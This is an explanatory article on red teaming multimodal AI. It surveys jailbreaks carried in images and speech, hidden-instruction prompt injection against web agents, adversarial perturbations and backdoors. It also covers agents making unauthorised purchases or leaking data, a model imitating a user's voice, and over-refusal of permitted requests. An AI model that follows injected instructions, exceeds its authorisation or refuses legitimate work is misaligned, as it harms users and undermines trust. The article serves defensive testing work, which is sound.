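# Red Teaming Multimodal AI: Scope, Skills and Maturity

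## What multimodal AI is and what red teaming means

A multimodal model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that takes in or produces more than one type of data, or modality, usually text, images, audio or video. Examples include a chatbot that answers questions about a photograph, a voice assistant, and a program that draws a picture from a written request. Red teaming is adversarial or exploratory probing of an AI system to discover failures that fixed tests may miss. Testers imitate attackers, or users who might trigger a failure by accident, hoping to find failures before they do damage.

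Red teaming came to AI from the military by way of computer security, and much of its recent growth came with chatbots that handled only text. Models that also handle images and sound can be attacked in more ways and can produce more kinds of harmful output. The paths these attacks take depend on how the model is built.

### From pixels and sound to numbers

Software splits text into short pieces called tokens, and a language model represents each token as an embedding, a list of numbers that places the token near others with similar meanings or uses. The model uses the whole sequence of embeddings to predict the next token. To process images or recordings, it also needs an encoder, a neural network that converts pixels or sound waves into embeddings.

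*MiniMind-O Technical Report* (2026) describes how a small open model processes speech and images. Two ready-made encoders, one for speech and one for pictures, convert their inputs into lists of numbers. A small two-layer network, the projector, maps those lists into the form that the language model uses for text. The mapped lists replace placeholders in the input sequence where the sound or picture belongs. The language model then processes a single sequence in which some items came from text and others from images or speech. Another module generates the spoken reply from the language model's internal states and the audio codes that module has produced so far.

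Larger systems follow the same plan. In *MiniCPM-o 4.5* (2026), the audio encoder first turns each second of sound into 50 units, and speech decoders convert the language model's output into a waveform. Designs differ in how much the modalities share. *Youtu-Parsing-Omni* (2026) gives vision and audio separate small entry stages, then sends both through a shared network that makes up most of the encoder. The model outputs only text. The model in *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) places text, images, video and audio in one representation space for searching and generates nothing. A query in any of the four, or in a mixture, can retrieve an item in any other.

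Representing speech and text in a shared space does not guarantee that a model handles both equally safely. A spoken request reaches the model as different numbers from the same request in writing, so a refusal learned from text may not carry over to speech. When it doesn't, the model has a cross-modal weakness, which is a failure that appears when content moves from one modality to another or when modalities combine. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), which describes the model's risks, tests and safeguards, reports that the model avoided unsafe answers at a rate of 0.95 in text and 0.93 in audio on the same safety tests. These figures are encouraging, but the spoken prompts came from a speech synthesiser, and OpenAI also saw anecdotal signs that background noise, echoes and poor recordings made the model less safe.

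### Chains, single networks and the safety stack

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes the original ChatGPT Voice as a chain of three models. One transcribed the user's speech, a language model wrote a reply, and a third model read the reply aloud. Responses were slow, and information could be lost between the models because a transcript leaves out tone of voice and any other sounds the microphone picked up. OpenAI replaced the chain with GPT-4o, a single network trained end to end to handle text, images and sound.

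The term "end to end" also covers systems with less tightly integrated parts. *OmniACBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that take in text, images and speech and reply aloud, classifies the MiniCPM-o family as end to end because its encoders, language model and decoders exchange internal states rather than transcripts, as a chain would. GPT-Live, which OpenAI launched in July 2026, combines the end-to-end and chained approaches. One model listens and speaks at the same time, and it passes questions that need a web search or longer reasoning to a separate model in the background. A tester of such a product has to examine both models and the hand-over between them.

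A safety stack surrounds the model, with layers that check requests, inputs and outputs and can block them. OpenAI described these layers for ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026. Classifiers check a request before it reaches the image model and block it if it breaks policy. A separate monitoring model then checks the text and pictures going into the image model, and afterwards the picture it generates. In the version OpenAI described for Images 2.5 in September, this last check happens before the user sees anything.

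In a voice chain, the user's words and the planned reply both exist as text, so a text classifier can check each one before the last model converts the reply to speech. An end-to-end model may have no such point for checks, in which case the developer has to create one. For GPT-4o, OpenAI transcribed the audio input and output and ran its existing text classifier over the transcripts. It also built a classifier that compares the output voice with the approved preset during speech and blocks the output if the two differ. In testing, the model had on rare occasions started to imitate the user's own voice, which a transcript would not show.

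In live conversation, the user may hear the start of a bad answer before a safety check reacts. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) says the system checks inputs and outputs during the conversation and can steer or interrupt a reply, play a spoken safety message, show support resources in text or end the call. The red team for GPT-Live worked with all system-level safeguards switched off to stress-test the model's own training, whereas the last of four rounds of outside testing for GPT-4o used the ordinary iPhone app. A failure found without safeguards may never reach a user, and a clean result in the app may be due entirely to a filter, so a red-team finding means little unless one knows which safeguards were active. These safeguards also change quickly, and OpenAI's *Deployment safety* index already lists later cards for GPT-Live-1.1 and Images 2.6.

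### How the term travelled

Accounts differ on why red teams are called red. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colour to the Prussian army, which in 1812 adopted a tabletop war game with blue pieces for its own forces and red for the enemy. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) credits the US military with the term and the Soviet Union with the colour. The term is easier to date than the colour, and *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) places its formal American use in the 1960s, in exercises that modelled Soviet behaviour against a blue team representing the United States.

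Military red teaming soon expanded beyond playing the enemy. The Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), a review for the US Department of Defense, recognised three roles for a red team: surrogate adversary, devil's advocate and source of independent judgement. All three involved "deliberate challenge" to an organisation's own plans and assumptions. One of the board's examples was a Navy programme, begun in the early 1970s, that searched for weaknesses the Soviet Union might exploit in American missile submarines. Its members worked from what physics and engineering allowed and did not have to think like Soviet officers. British defence doctrine still uses the term in this wide sense. Its definition, which the UK Resilience Academy repeats, describes structured, creative and critical thinking that supports a better decision, and does not mention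 an enemy.

Computer security adopted the role of surrogate adversary and largely dropped the others. Majumdar and colleagues report that the US National Security Agency set up teams in the 1980s to attack classified systems. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a red team as a group authorized to emulate a potential adversary's attack on an enterprise's security posture. The team must also demonstrate what works for the defenders, known as the blue team.

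*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) recommended red teaming for AI. That same year, Microsoft formally established an AI red team, which first worked on conventional security flaws and inputs that evade classifiers. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, and the following summer more than 2,000 volunteers at the hacker conference DEF CON tried to get large language models to produce harmful content. Red teaming increasingly came to mean, as Gillespie and colleagues put it, provoking a model into undesired or incorrect responses. NIST's entry for *artificial intelligence red-teaming* describes organised testing that looks for weaknesses in an AI system, frequently under controlled conditions and with the developers' help. It leaves out the adversary and blue team that were part of the term's earlier meaning.

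When AI borrowed the term red teaming, the target changed from an organisation's defences to a model's behaviour, and an adversary became optional. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found that participants in a workshop on AI testing generally agreed that red teaming involves adversarial methods, though a dissenting group thought safety testing often needs no adversary. Repairs also differ, because a few lines of code often close a software hole, whereas many well-known AI weaknesses have no known fix. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, give the example of images altered to fool a classifier, which researchers have studied for over a decade with little progress on robustness. They add that conventional computing also has a few weaknesses with no known fix.

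Two groups of critics think red teaming lost something valuable as it was adapted to AI. Sinha and colleagues think it lost the realistic adversary, and they want AI red teaming to become a specialism within security. They cite a literature review in which none of the 69 papers on security red teams mentioned exploiting an AI component, and none of the 99 papers on AI red teams reported vulnerability scanning or a preparation stage before the test. Majumdar and colleagues think it lost critical thinking. They argue that a red team in the old sense would question whether a product needs AI at all, long before there is a model to attack.

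Both criticisms are persuasive, and both are reasons to examine whole systems rather than isolated models. They differ on whether red teaming covers harm to ordinary users. If red teaming means emulating an adversary, it excludes harm to people with no hostile purpose, and with a voice assistant or an image generator that excludes a great deal. Official definitions may eventually settle the question. In April 2025, the international standards bodies ISO/IEC registered a project for a technical specification on AI red teaming, with definitions in its scope.

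### Microsoft's ontology

A threat model describes who might cause harm, by what route, through which weakness and with what result. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) present the standard form that Microsoft's AI red team uses to write threat models. They call it an ontology, meaning a fixed set of components and the relations between them. It draws on more than 80 operations, and they illustrate it with an assistant that summarises a user's email.

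| Component | What it covers | The email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| System | The model or application under test, end to end | A language model with access to the user's mailbox |
| Actor | The person whose behaviour the testers imitate | A scammer who sends the user an email |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures | The stages of an attack, the methods at each stage and the steps for reproducing it | An instruction hidden in the email, telling the assistant to output a malicious link |
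| Weakness | The vulnerability that makes the attack possible | The model's difficulty in telling instructions from data |
| Impact | The harm that follows | Stolen data or malicious software on the user's computer |

The technique in the third row is indirect prompt injection, in which the model reads instructions hidden in other material and follows them as if the user had given them. The table shows that the parts of one attack can be in different places. The scammer never interacts with the assistant, the weakness is in the language model, and the damage occurs on the user's computer after a click. Testers who typed hostile questions into the model by itself could work for weeks without finding this attack. If the assistant also processed attached pictures, the third row would need a second entry, because pictures can contain instructions too.

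Real attacks seldom involve just one technique, one weakness and one impact. Bullwinkel and colleagues divide the impacts into security, such as the theft of data or passwords, and safety, such as hate speech or content that encourages self-harm. Although impact comes last in the ontology, they advise starting there and working backwards, because a plan that begins with clever attacks tends to produce findings with little bearing on real risks. Testers can then narrow the choice of impacts by considering what the system can do and where people use it. For example, a language model deserves closer scrutiny when it summarises patient records than when it helps with short stories.

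The actor does not have to be hostile. The email could come from an honest colleague who has pasted in a list of instructions for somebody else, and the assistant could obey the list when it should have summarised it. The system and its weakness are the same, but nobody has attacked anything. In a real operation, Microsoft's testers played people in distress, including one who had lost a loved one and one who spoke of self-harm, in long conversations with a chatbot to see how it would respond. Bullwinkel and colleagues judge that harmful content is probably worse when a benign user triggers it by accident than when an attacker forces it out, yet they note that most safety research assumes an attacker. GPT-4o's unprompted imitation of a user's voice is another accident of this kind.

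The form lacks a row for how often a failure occurs, which matters for a system that can answer the same prompt differently each time. It also lacks one for how many people a failure would affect. It doesn't cover remedies, because Microsoft's red team identifies risks and leaves fixing them to the product teams. The form's designers concede that frameworks of this kind are often too restrictive, and they invite other teams to take the parts they need.

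### Penetration tests, benchmarks and audits

The most widely repeated definition under NIST's *penetration testing* entry describes assessors trying to circumvent or defeat a system's security features, typically under specific constraints. The Cyber Scheme's *Red Team Definition*, which a British body drew up with the security industry, distinguishes red teaming from penetration testing by its scope and stealth. Penetration testers look for exploitable holes in an agreed part of the infrastructure, while a red team simulates the attack a likely adversary would choose and tries to evade detection, to test whether the defenders notice and respond.

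By that standard, much AI red teaming is closer to a penetration test, since the developers know about it and often take part. But while penetration testers look for ways past a security feature, AI red teamers also look for cases in which every security feature works and the system still harms someone.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed method of scoring. It lets developers compare models on common ground with little effort, but it can only measure harms that somebody has already defined. Red teaming takes far more human effort and can find harms that nobody has defined yet. For example, Bullwinkel and colleagues connected a language model to speech recognition and a synthetic voice to learn whether the combination could run a scam by itself, which no existing dataset tested. Each method can contribute to the other, and OpenAI based several quantitative evaluations on the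 material that red teamers gathered on GPT-4o.

An auditor checks whether an organisation meets a written requirement. In a NIST guide to security testing, Souppaya and Scarfone (2008) list verifying compliance and finding vulnerabilities as separate purposes, although one can serve the other. For example, LIMSWiki's *Penetration test* article notes that the payment card industry's security standard requires regular penetration tests. An auditor might likewise ask for evidence of red teaming. However, CSET states that red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot prove that none does. A report with no findings is therefore only weak evidence that a system has no weaknesses.

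These distinctions blur in practice. If a developer automatically runs a file of adversarial prompts against each new version of a model, the exercise is a benchmark, even though the prompts are hostile, because it can only detect failures that the people who compiled the file foresaw. In security, The Cyber Scheme similarly classes running automated tools and reading their results as vulnerability assessment, a more basic service than penetration testing or red teaming. OpenAI draws a similar line for GPT-Live, reporting its synthetic spoken prompts as evaluations and its red teaming in a separate chapter. Automated testing can still be red teaming, however. PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source testing tool, can send stored prompts, but it can also run attack strategies that adjust to the target's replies. When each attempt depends on the result of the last, the search is open-ended and counts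 as red teaming, whether a person or a program chooses the attempts.

Bias testing is harder to classify. Microsoft's testers gave an image generator everyday office prompts that did not specify gender and counted how it depicted the people. Sinha and colleagues require red teaming to emulate an adversary, so this test would not qualify under their rule. It does qualify under NIST's wording, and Microsoft treats it as red teaming with an average user as the actor. The broader definition is better while testers are still finding out which situations reveal the bias. Once they repeat the count with a fixed list of prompts at every release, they are running a benchmark.

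The last difficulty is whether red teaming should cover flaws that have nothing to do with AI. Microsoft's team found that an outdated component in a video-processing service would let a malicious file reach the service's internal resources. A conventional penetration tester could have found the same flaw. It is out of scope if the system under test is the model alone, but in scope if the system is the product, because, as Sinha and colleagues argue, attackers take the path of least resistance and do not care which kind of engineer is responsible for it. They are responding to others who regard AI and software as different in kind and want separate disclosure centres and bounty programmes for AI vulnerabilities. Under that arrangement, a malicious video file would be reported to one centre and an instruction hidden in the frames of the same video to another.

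## Testing what goes in: images, sound, video and files

OpenAI built GPT-4o to accept any combination of text, images, audio and video, and to answer in any combination of text, images and audio. Excluding the case with no input, the four input types give 2⁴ − 1 = 15 combinations. The three output types likewise give 2³ − 1 = 7. A tester therefore faces 15 × 7 = 105 pairings of input and output, and most kinds of harm can occur in most of them, in any language. GPT-4o's outside red teamers spoke 45 languages between them. With those languages and ten categories of harm, there are 105 × 10 × 45 = 47,250 combinations of pairing, harm and language.

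A hundred testers would have more than 470 cells each, and a single attempt per cell would prove little. The total number of cells overstates the work in one respect, since a photograph without words belongs to no language, but understates it in others. A picture can show a scene, a line of writing or both, and the grid leaves out anything earlier in the conversation. *Omni-SafetyBench* (Pan, Fu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for models that handle sight and sound together, needed 24 forms of input to represent nine of the fifteen combinations. None of the four rounds of outside testing for GPT-4o covered all four inputs together. The model accepted speech and text in the first round, images as well in the next two, and audio and video in the last.

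Any team's coverage, the share of this space it has tested, will be low, so every team has to choose which cells to test. If the safety a model learned in text carried over to every other input, testers could work in text alone, which would cut the grid to a fifteenth of its size, or 3,150 cells.

### Does safety learned in text carry over?

The argument that safety training on text carries over to images and speech has three premises. The first is that this training teaches a model to respond to what a request means, whatever its wording. The second is that the encoders give a spoken or pictured request an internal representation close to that of the same request in writing. The third is that the model treats similar representations alike, so if it has learned to refuse the written request, it also refuses the spoken or pictured one. If any of these premises is false, a good result on text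 is weak evidence of how the model handles images or speech.

Tests across languages offer some support for the first premise. Microsoft gave its Phi-3.5 models safety training only in English, then tested them in Chinese, Spanish and Dutch as well, and Bullwinkel and colleagues report that refusals carried over surprisingly well. For speech, GPT-4o's scores for avoiding unsafe answers, 0.95 in text and 0.93 in audio, support the whole argument. The model also scored almost the same for not refusing legitimate requests, 0.81 in text and 0.82 in audio, so its safety in audio did not come from refusing more. OpenAI then tested the model with 27 English voices from a wide range of countries, alongside its own preset voices, and found no difference in the model's safety behaviour.

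Bullwinkel and colleagues describe an operation against a vision-language model, which takes an image and a text prompt and answers in text. The model usually refused when testers typed a request for help with something illegal, but often complied when the instructions appeared as writing on an image. The team attributes this to insufficient safety training but gives no rates, so the case shows that a gap can exist but not how large it is.

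In *Beyond Words*, Derner and Batistič (2025) measured the gap across seven languages. They drew three random samples of 140 prompts from a public set of 1,402 hostile prompts, taking 20 from each of seven categories of harm. Software translated the prompts from English into six other languages, including Valencian, a regional language of Spain. Three models then received every prompt as text and as a plain picture of the text, each with and without a known jailbreak in the system instructions. Each sample produced 11,760 conversations, and another model, GPT-4o, judged whether the answers were harmful. The table gives the average share of harmful answers without the jailbreak, first for text and then for the picture.

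| Model | English | Slovenian | Valencian |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1% → 5% | 2% → 21% | 1% → 32% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 11% → 4% | 5% → 22% | 3% → 6% |
| Qwen2-VL | 2% → 3% | 9% → 29% | 5% → 16% |

In English, the picture made little difference, and on Llama 4 Scout it was safer than the text. In Slovenian, it raised the rate on all three models, and GPT-4.1 mini's refusals fell from 79% to 54%. Poor translation cannot easily explain the increase, because the text and the picture contained the same translated sentence. Adding the jailbreak to pictures did not reliably raise the rate, and on GPT-4.1 mini in Valencian the rate fell from 32% to 21%. Derner and Batistič acknowledge that all seven languages use the Latin alphabet and that they checked only some of the judge's verdicts by hand. They ran every test on one day in June 2025, so the models are now well over a year old.

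The good result for GPT-4o and the bad ones for pictures can both be right, because how well refusal training carries over varies with the model, the language and the form of the input. An average of 0.93 can be accurate even if one of the results in it is far lower. The second premise is probably the one that fails. A model may read Slovenian in a picture well enough to answer the question, yet represent it too differently from the sentences on which it learned to refuse.

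Pan and colleagues tested carry-over more directly by giving MiniCPM-o 2.6, a small open model, extra safety training on text-only examples. Harmful answers to text requests fell from 15.6% to 5.7%. The training also reduced harmful answers to requests that used pictures or speech, though by a smaller proportion. They fell from 62.3% to 40.5% when part of the request was writing in a picture, and from 49.8% to 26.8% when part of it was synthetic speech. Training on pictures paired with text brought the picture figure down to 13.6%. Requests that combined text, a picture and speech still drew harmful answers about a quarter of the time.

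The benchmark itself puts the same 972 harmful requests, none of them with a jailbreak, into all 24 forms. A model that cannot make out a noisy recording will look safe because it has nothing to answer, so Pan and colleagues also ask the model to describe each input and count only those it understood:

harmful-answer rate = harmful answers to inputs the model understood ÷ all inputs the model understood

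Pan and colleagues presented results for eleven models in November 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro gave harmful answers to 6.8% of requests in a single modality, 19.8% when text came with one other modality, and 27.5% when text, sound and vision came together. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate rose only from 7.3% to 11.3%, so newer models are not always more consistent across input types. The hardest input also varied by model. Seven of the eleven were weakest when sound, vision and text came together, but Gemini 2.5 Pro was weakest on noisy speech paired with text, and MiniCPM-o 2.6 on a picture that combined a scene with writing. A team that tests one modality to represent the hardest input may therefore pick the wrong one.

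### Four classes of input weakness

Four kinds of input problems each need their own kind of test: meaning carried in another form, tiny perturbations, instructions hidden in media, and flaws in the software that parses files.

The Microsoft and Slovenian tests used pictures of writing to carry meaning in another form. These attacks succeed when the model understands the request but does not refuse it. An attacker can also split the meaning between inputs so that the text looks innocent by itself. *Video-SafetyBench* (2025) compares openly harmful questions about videos with innocent-looking ones. Qwen-VL-Max, from the Chinese company Alibaba, gave unsafe answers to 25.4% of the openly harmful questions and 78.3% of the innocent-looking ones. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the figures were 28.9% and 64.1%. A filter that read only the user's question would let most of the innocent-looking ones through.

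Testers can tell whether the video or the question causes such a failure by changing one at a time. *V-DEAL* (2026), which draws on 5,020 videos from three benchmarks, compares four conditions: a harmful or a harmless question without any video, and a harmful or a harmless question with a harmful video. A model may also fail because it never noticed the harmful material. *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models* (2025) tests for this by inserting violent, criminal or pornographic clips into 200 ordinary videos and asking five models whether such content is present, counting each "no" as a failure. A model that misses the clip needs better perception, while one that describes the clip and then helps with it needs better refusals.

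*A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) covers research in which simple changes to the speed, pitch, emotion or accent of speech made attacks significantly more successful. Earlier work reviewed in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found that harmful spoken questions succeeded 69% of the time on average against open models, and that simple manipulation of the sound could reach a 45% success rate. OpenAI also saw anecdotal signs that GPT-4o became less safe when someone interrupted it mid-reply, deliberately or accidentally, a situation with no equivalent in a written test suite.

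Researchers disagree about whether speech is more dangerous than text. The survey includes a large comparison in which audio attacks succeeded more often. *Now You Hear Me* (2026) reports that delivering one type of written jailbreak as speech raised its success rate against GPT-4o Realtime from 44% to 58% on one set of requests and from 40% to 67% on another, but slightly lowered it against Qwen2.5-Omni. In *The Alignment Curse* (2026), a comparison of five models, text attacks succeeded most often on average, and text attacks converted to speech did about as well as attacks designed for audio, or better. The answer evidently depends on the model and the attack. A red team's existing text jailbreaks are a sensible place to start with audio, though they will miss weaknesses that depend on the sound of a voice.

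The source of the speech also matters. OpenAI tested GPT-Live with recordings from consenting users and with synthetic prompts, both chosen to be difficult. On emotional reliance, GPT-Live-1 scored 0.82 for safety with the recordings and 0.91 with the synthetic prompts. On mental health, it scored 0.90 with the recordings and 0.84 with the synthetic prompts. The two sets contained different requests, so these differences do not isolate the effect of a real voice. However, OpenAI cautions that strong results on the synthetic set may not carry over to real use.

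Tiny perturbations leave a picture or recording looking or sounding normal to a person. Kapoor, Pradhan and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems*, write the altered input as x′ = x + δ, where x is the original and δ is the change. A budget, for which the usual symbol is ε (epsilon), limits the size of the change:

‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The double bars stand for a measure of size, and researchers use several. One is the largest change to any single pixel, another is the number of pixels changed, and others combine the changes across the whole picture. The attacker looks for a δ within the budget using the model's loss J, which grows as the output f(x′) moves away from a given answer. To get a particular wrong answer yₜ, the attacker minimises J(f(x′), yₜ). To get any wrong answer, the attacker maximises J(f(x′), y), where y is the right answer.

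Kapoor and colleagues describe attacks that make a speech recogniser transcribe a recording as a phrase of the attacker's choosing, sometimes through changes that people cannot hear. Attacks on video can succeed by altering very few frames. They also map attacks that use one modality to disturb a model's handling of another, but they list none in which text or sound disturbs the handling of video.

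It is debatable how much time a red team should spend on these attacks. Many need a lot of computation and full access to the model, which most commercial systems do not give. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that basic techniques often work just as well and sometimes better, and recommend trying those first. That advice is good for products that outsiders can reach only through an app or an interface, but weaker for open models, which anyone can download and study from the inside, and for products built on them.

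Instructions hidden in media are a form of indirect prompt injection, and the user is usually the victim. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research on text too faint for a user to notice in a screenshot, text that appears only after software shrinks the picture, and small or low-contrast instructions in medical images. A filter for hateful or violent content may find nothing in such an image, because an instruction to open a link or leave something out of a summary contains neither. Testers therefore have to compare what the model did with what the user asked for.

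File-parsing flaws arise earlier still, because ordinary software has to open and decode a video file before an encoder can process it. In Microsoft's video-processing case, the outdated component that exposed internal resources was FFmpeg, a widely used open-source tool for handling video and sound. Bullwinkel and colleagues classify the flaw as server-side request forgery, in which an outsider gets a server to make requests they could not make directly. An attacker may also have been able to gain wider privileges.

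The service updated FFmpeg to a secure version and moved the component into an isolated environment with no network access, which limits the damage if someone finds another flaw of the same type. Safety training could not have prevented the attack, because the attack did not depend on the model's behaviour. A filter that inspects video frames would not have helped either, because software has to parse the file before there are any frames to inspect. To test for this type of attack, a tester needs a list of every component that handles an uploaded file, and its version, more than a collection of hostile prompts.

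### What a model infers from a voice or a face

An ordinary recording can also lead to harm if the model uses it to identify the speaker or to guess things about them that no recording could establish. Identifying speakers threatens privacy, especially for private individuals, and could aid surveillance.

OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse requests to identify someone by voice unless the content of the recording explicitly identifies the speaker. The model may still name the source of a famous quotation. For example, if an unknown person reads out the opening of the Gettysburg Address, the model should attribute the words to Abraham Lincoln, but it should refuse to name a celebrity who reads out a random sentence.

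The test for this rule needs both requests the model should refuse and requests it should answer. An early version of GPT-4o behaved correctly on 83% of the requests it should refuse, and the deployed version on 98%. On requests it should answer, the figure rose from 70% to 83%, so the deployed model still refused about one permitted request in six. A test made up only of forbidden requests would not detect this problem, known as over-refusal, and would give a perfect score to a model that refused everything.

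Under OpenAI's policy, the model should decline to guess traits that audio alone cannot establish, such as a speaker's intelligence, religion or politics. Audio can plausibly indicate an accent or nationality, so the model should answer questions about those with a hedge, for example that the speaker sounds British. Correct behaviour on the two types together rose from 60% in the early version to 84% in the deployed one. The combined figure does not show how much of the remaining 16% was guesses about traits such as religion and how much was needless refusals to describe an accent, though the guesses would be much worse.

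For GPT-Live, OpenAI again had red teamers test speaker identification and sensitive traits, and added tests for voices that sound like a child's. Images raise the same questions. GPT-4o's red teamers examined whether it would identify people and work out locations, but for image risks the system card relies largely on the cards for two earlier models. The rule for voices extends naturally to photographs, where a name badge is content that identifies someone and a face is not. But safety carries over unevenly between types of input, so a team would have to test faces separately rather than infer the result from the figures for voices.

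### When the model acts on what it sees

A user can ignore a bad answer, but an agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) may have bought something or sent a file before the user notices. Two types are common on web pages: computer-use agents, which receive only a screenshot and decide where to click, and browser-use agents, which also receive a list of the page's buttons, links and other interactive elements. Either can treat text on the page as an instruction. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use*, which accompanied Claude Opus 4.5, describes prompt injection, the attack that exploits this weakness, as "far from a solved problem", particularly as models take more real-world actions.

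*VPI-Bench* (2025) provides a baseline from earlier Claude models working as computer-use agents. On Amazon pages, Claude Sonnet 3.5 carried out the attacker's task in 4% of cases and Sonnet 3.7 in 32%. On BBC pages, the rates were 0% and 17%. Rates for both models were higher on email and chat, often exceeding 40%. The newer model may have been more vulnerable because it was better at following instructions, although the benchmark does not establish the cause. Bullwinkel and colleagues raise the same possibility about Microsoft's larger Phi-3 models, which generally followed instructions better than the smaller ones.

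The purpose of the attacks in *VPI-Bench* is stated openly on the page. Zhang and colleagues studied a less obvious threat, in which a pop-up looks like an ordinary notice and the harmful destination behind its button does not appear in the screenshot. A defence that examines only the screenshot lacks the information to judge whether the click is safe. The researchers prepared 360 pages based on ten real websites, using local copies, made-up credentials and harmless files. An adaptive attacker who knew how the defence worked could revise each page up to ten times in response to feedback.

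The study records how far each attack gets. Diversion means the agent reaches the attacker's page, engagement means it interacts with that page, and compromise means it completes the harmful action, such as entering text in a fake sign-in form or downloading a file. Adaptive attacks achieved compromise in 91.9% of cases on average across ten defence set-ups for computer-use agents, and in 92.0% across eleven for browser-use agents. Pages that had worked against one agent also worked against others without further revision. Separating the stages helps the people fixing an agent, because one that clicks on a pop-up and then stops at the sign-in form has a different problem from one that types in a password.

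Developers report much lower figures for recent models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes an outside test by Gray Swan, a company that makes automated red-teaming tools. The test used 1,810 indirect injection attacks on coding, tool use and computer use. The estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the news site The Decoder, Claude Opus 5 scored 2.0% on a Gray Swan test with the same number of attempts, and no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios that Anthropic ran.

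Much of the gap between 2% and 92% probably comes from the difference in attackers. Gray Swan's set for GPT-6 Astra consists of selected attacks from earlier competitions, so it measures resistance to existing attacks. Zhang and colleagues let the attacker study the defence and try again. The pages and tasks also differ, so the two numbers are not directly comparable. A product team needs both measurements, but the adaptive one is the better guide to what a determined attacker could do, because such an attacker will also try methods the developer has not seen.

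Agents also cause damage without an attacker. OpenAI tested its models in realistic workplace software with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions, but always left a safe way to finish the task. GPT-5.6 Sol produced an unintended outcome, such as a data leak or an unauthorised purchase, in 18.8% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 3.4%. A policy telling the models when to stop and ask the user lowered these rates to 8.0% and 3.0%. For GPT-6 Astra, the policy reduced unauthorised transactions from 6.8% to 4.3% but left data leaks about the same (4.3% without it and 4.5% with it).

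If a robot relies on cameras and microphones, someone can also try to influence it without controlling a web page or a file. A sign, object or sound within range of its sensors may be enough. The evidence for this comes from related systems. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* includes an attack on audio models that still works when the sound travels through the air. Kapoor and colleagues describe image classifiers that learned hidden behaviour, called a backdoor, from poisoned training data. Real objects or reflected light can trigger it. Neither result proves that a particular robot is vulnerable, but both are reasons to test with physical objects and sounds as well as digital files.

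The consequences are also harder to undo, because a robot that moves at the wrong moment may injure someone, whereas an agent's user can sometimes cancel a purchase. Testers can use the stages that Zhang and colleagues use for web agents, recording whether the robot left its task, whether it started the attacker's task and whether it finished that task. They would need to start in simulation and then repeat the test on the real robot, with people out of reach, because a simulation may not reproduce the glare, echoes and clutter of the place where the robot will work.

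## Testing what comes out: pictures, voices and video

Generated pictures, voices and video do harm through what they show or say, often to people who have never used the product. They can make a real person appear to do or say something they never did or said, be mistaken for a record of a real event, distress people more than a written description would, and spread far beyond the chat that produced them.

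Likeness became a more pressing problem when generators could work from photographs. OpenAI (2025) warned of new risks when it moved image generation from a separate model, DALL·E, into GPT-4o itself, which could alter pictures that users uploaded. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) states that the model's greater realism could, without safeguards, allow more convincing deepfakes (realistic fakes of real people, places or events). A fake photograph of a flooded high street looks more like proof than a false sentence saying the town has flooded.

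OpenAI restricted erotic and violent speech in GPT-4o because such material may be more evocative or harmful when spoken than when written. Restricting how people reuse outputs is harder. A picture saved from a chat loses the surrounding conversation, including any warning that the picture is invented. OpenAI therefore attaches metadata recording a picture's origin in the industry format C2PA, and for Images 2.5 it added SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind. Testers should crop, compress and screenshot the pictures, as ordinary users do, and check which marks survive. A screenshot, for example, doesn't keep the original file's metadata.

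Some output is harmful whatever anyone does with it. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is the clearest case. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF, 2026), a British charity that finds and assesses such material, identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 the year before. It placed 65% of them in the most extreme legal category, compared with 43% of the non-AI criminal videos it saw. The counts include only what analysts found, so better detection may explain some of the rise, though hardly all of it. In November 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a classifier that detects CSAM in images, with sections on offline tests, live use and performance across demographic groups.

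Some output is harmful only because of how it is used. A generated picture of a dented car does harm when someone sends it to an insurer to support a false claim, and a friendly voice asking for a date of birth may belong to a bank or a thief. A fake nude of a real person is harmful in itself and does further harm when someone sends it to her employer. Filters can check content, but to find harmful uses, a red team has to act out the whole scheme, including what happens after the output leaves the product.

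### The four checks on a picture

Images 2.5 checks the request, then any picture the user supplies, then the two together, and finally the image it generates. The first check uses a language model to compare the request with OpenAI's policies before the image model receives it. Testers need to try requests in several languages, requests that are worded indirectly, and requests that make sense only with the earlier conversation. To measure over-refusal, they also need to try legitimate requests that resemble forbidden ones, such as a battlefield scene for a history lesson.

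The second check applies classifiers to uploaded pictures. Suitable test material includes photographs of varying quality, pictures that contain writing, and rough sketches, which Images 2.5 can turn into finished images. A photograph of a clothed adult should pass this check, so the third check matters. It looks for malicious edits by analysing the picture and the request together. OpenAI did not list it among the layers for Images 2.0. Testers can keep the photograph fixed while changing the instruction, then do the reverse, to find which combinations get through.

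Consent is harder to check. Someone editing her own holiday photograph and a stranger editing the same one may submit identical files and words, in which case the developer can't distinguish them from the input. The developer therefore has to choose a rule for all edits of real people, and testers can only establish whether the system applies it consistently.

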